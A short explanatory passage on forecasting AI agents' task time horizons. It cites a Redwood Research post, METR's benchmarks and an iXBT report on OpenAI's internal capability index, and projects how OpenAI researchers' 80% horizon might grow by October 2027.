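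In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt reports that the 50% time horizon on software tasks whose results are easy to check seems to be about 20 times as long as on METR's suite. He had expected it to be four times as long. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, the horizon is shorter than on METR's suite. A forecast of the time horizon therefore needs to specify the kind of work as well as the success rate. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, quoted by Newsroom America, was not surprised that models do worse on open-ended tasks and welcomed METR's move towards testing them.

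Capability scores continued to follow the faster trend. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), on the Russian site iXBT, reports that frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the ECI. At five points per doubling of the horizon, that is a doubling every 3.7 months, close to METR's figure.

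OpenAI's next reports could show whether Naam or the people who extrapolate benchmarks are right. The 80% horizon in OpenAI researchers' work will be about 25 minutes in October 2027 if it keeps growing as slowly as the table implies, or about two and three-quarter hours if it grows at METR's benchmark rate from now on.
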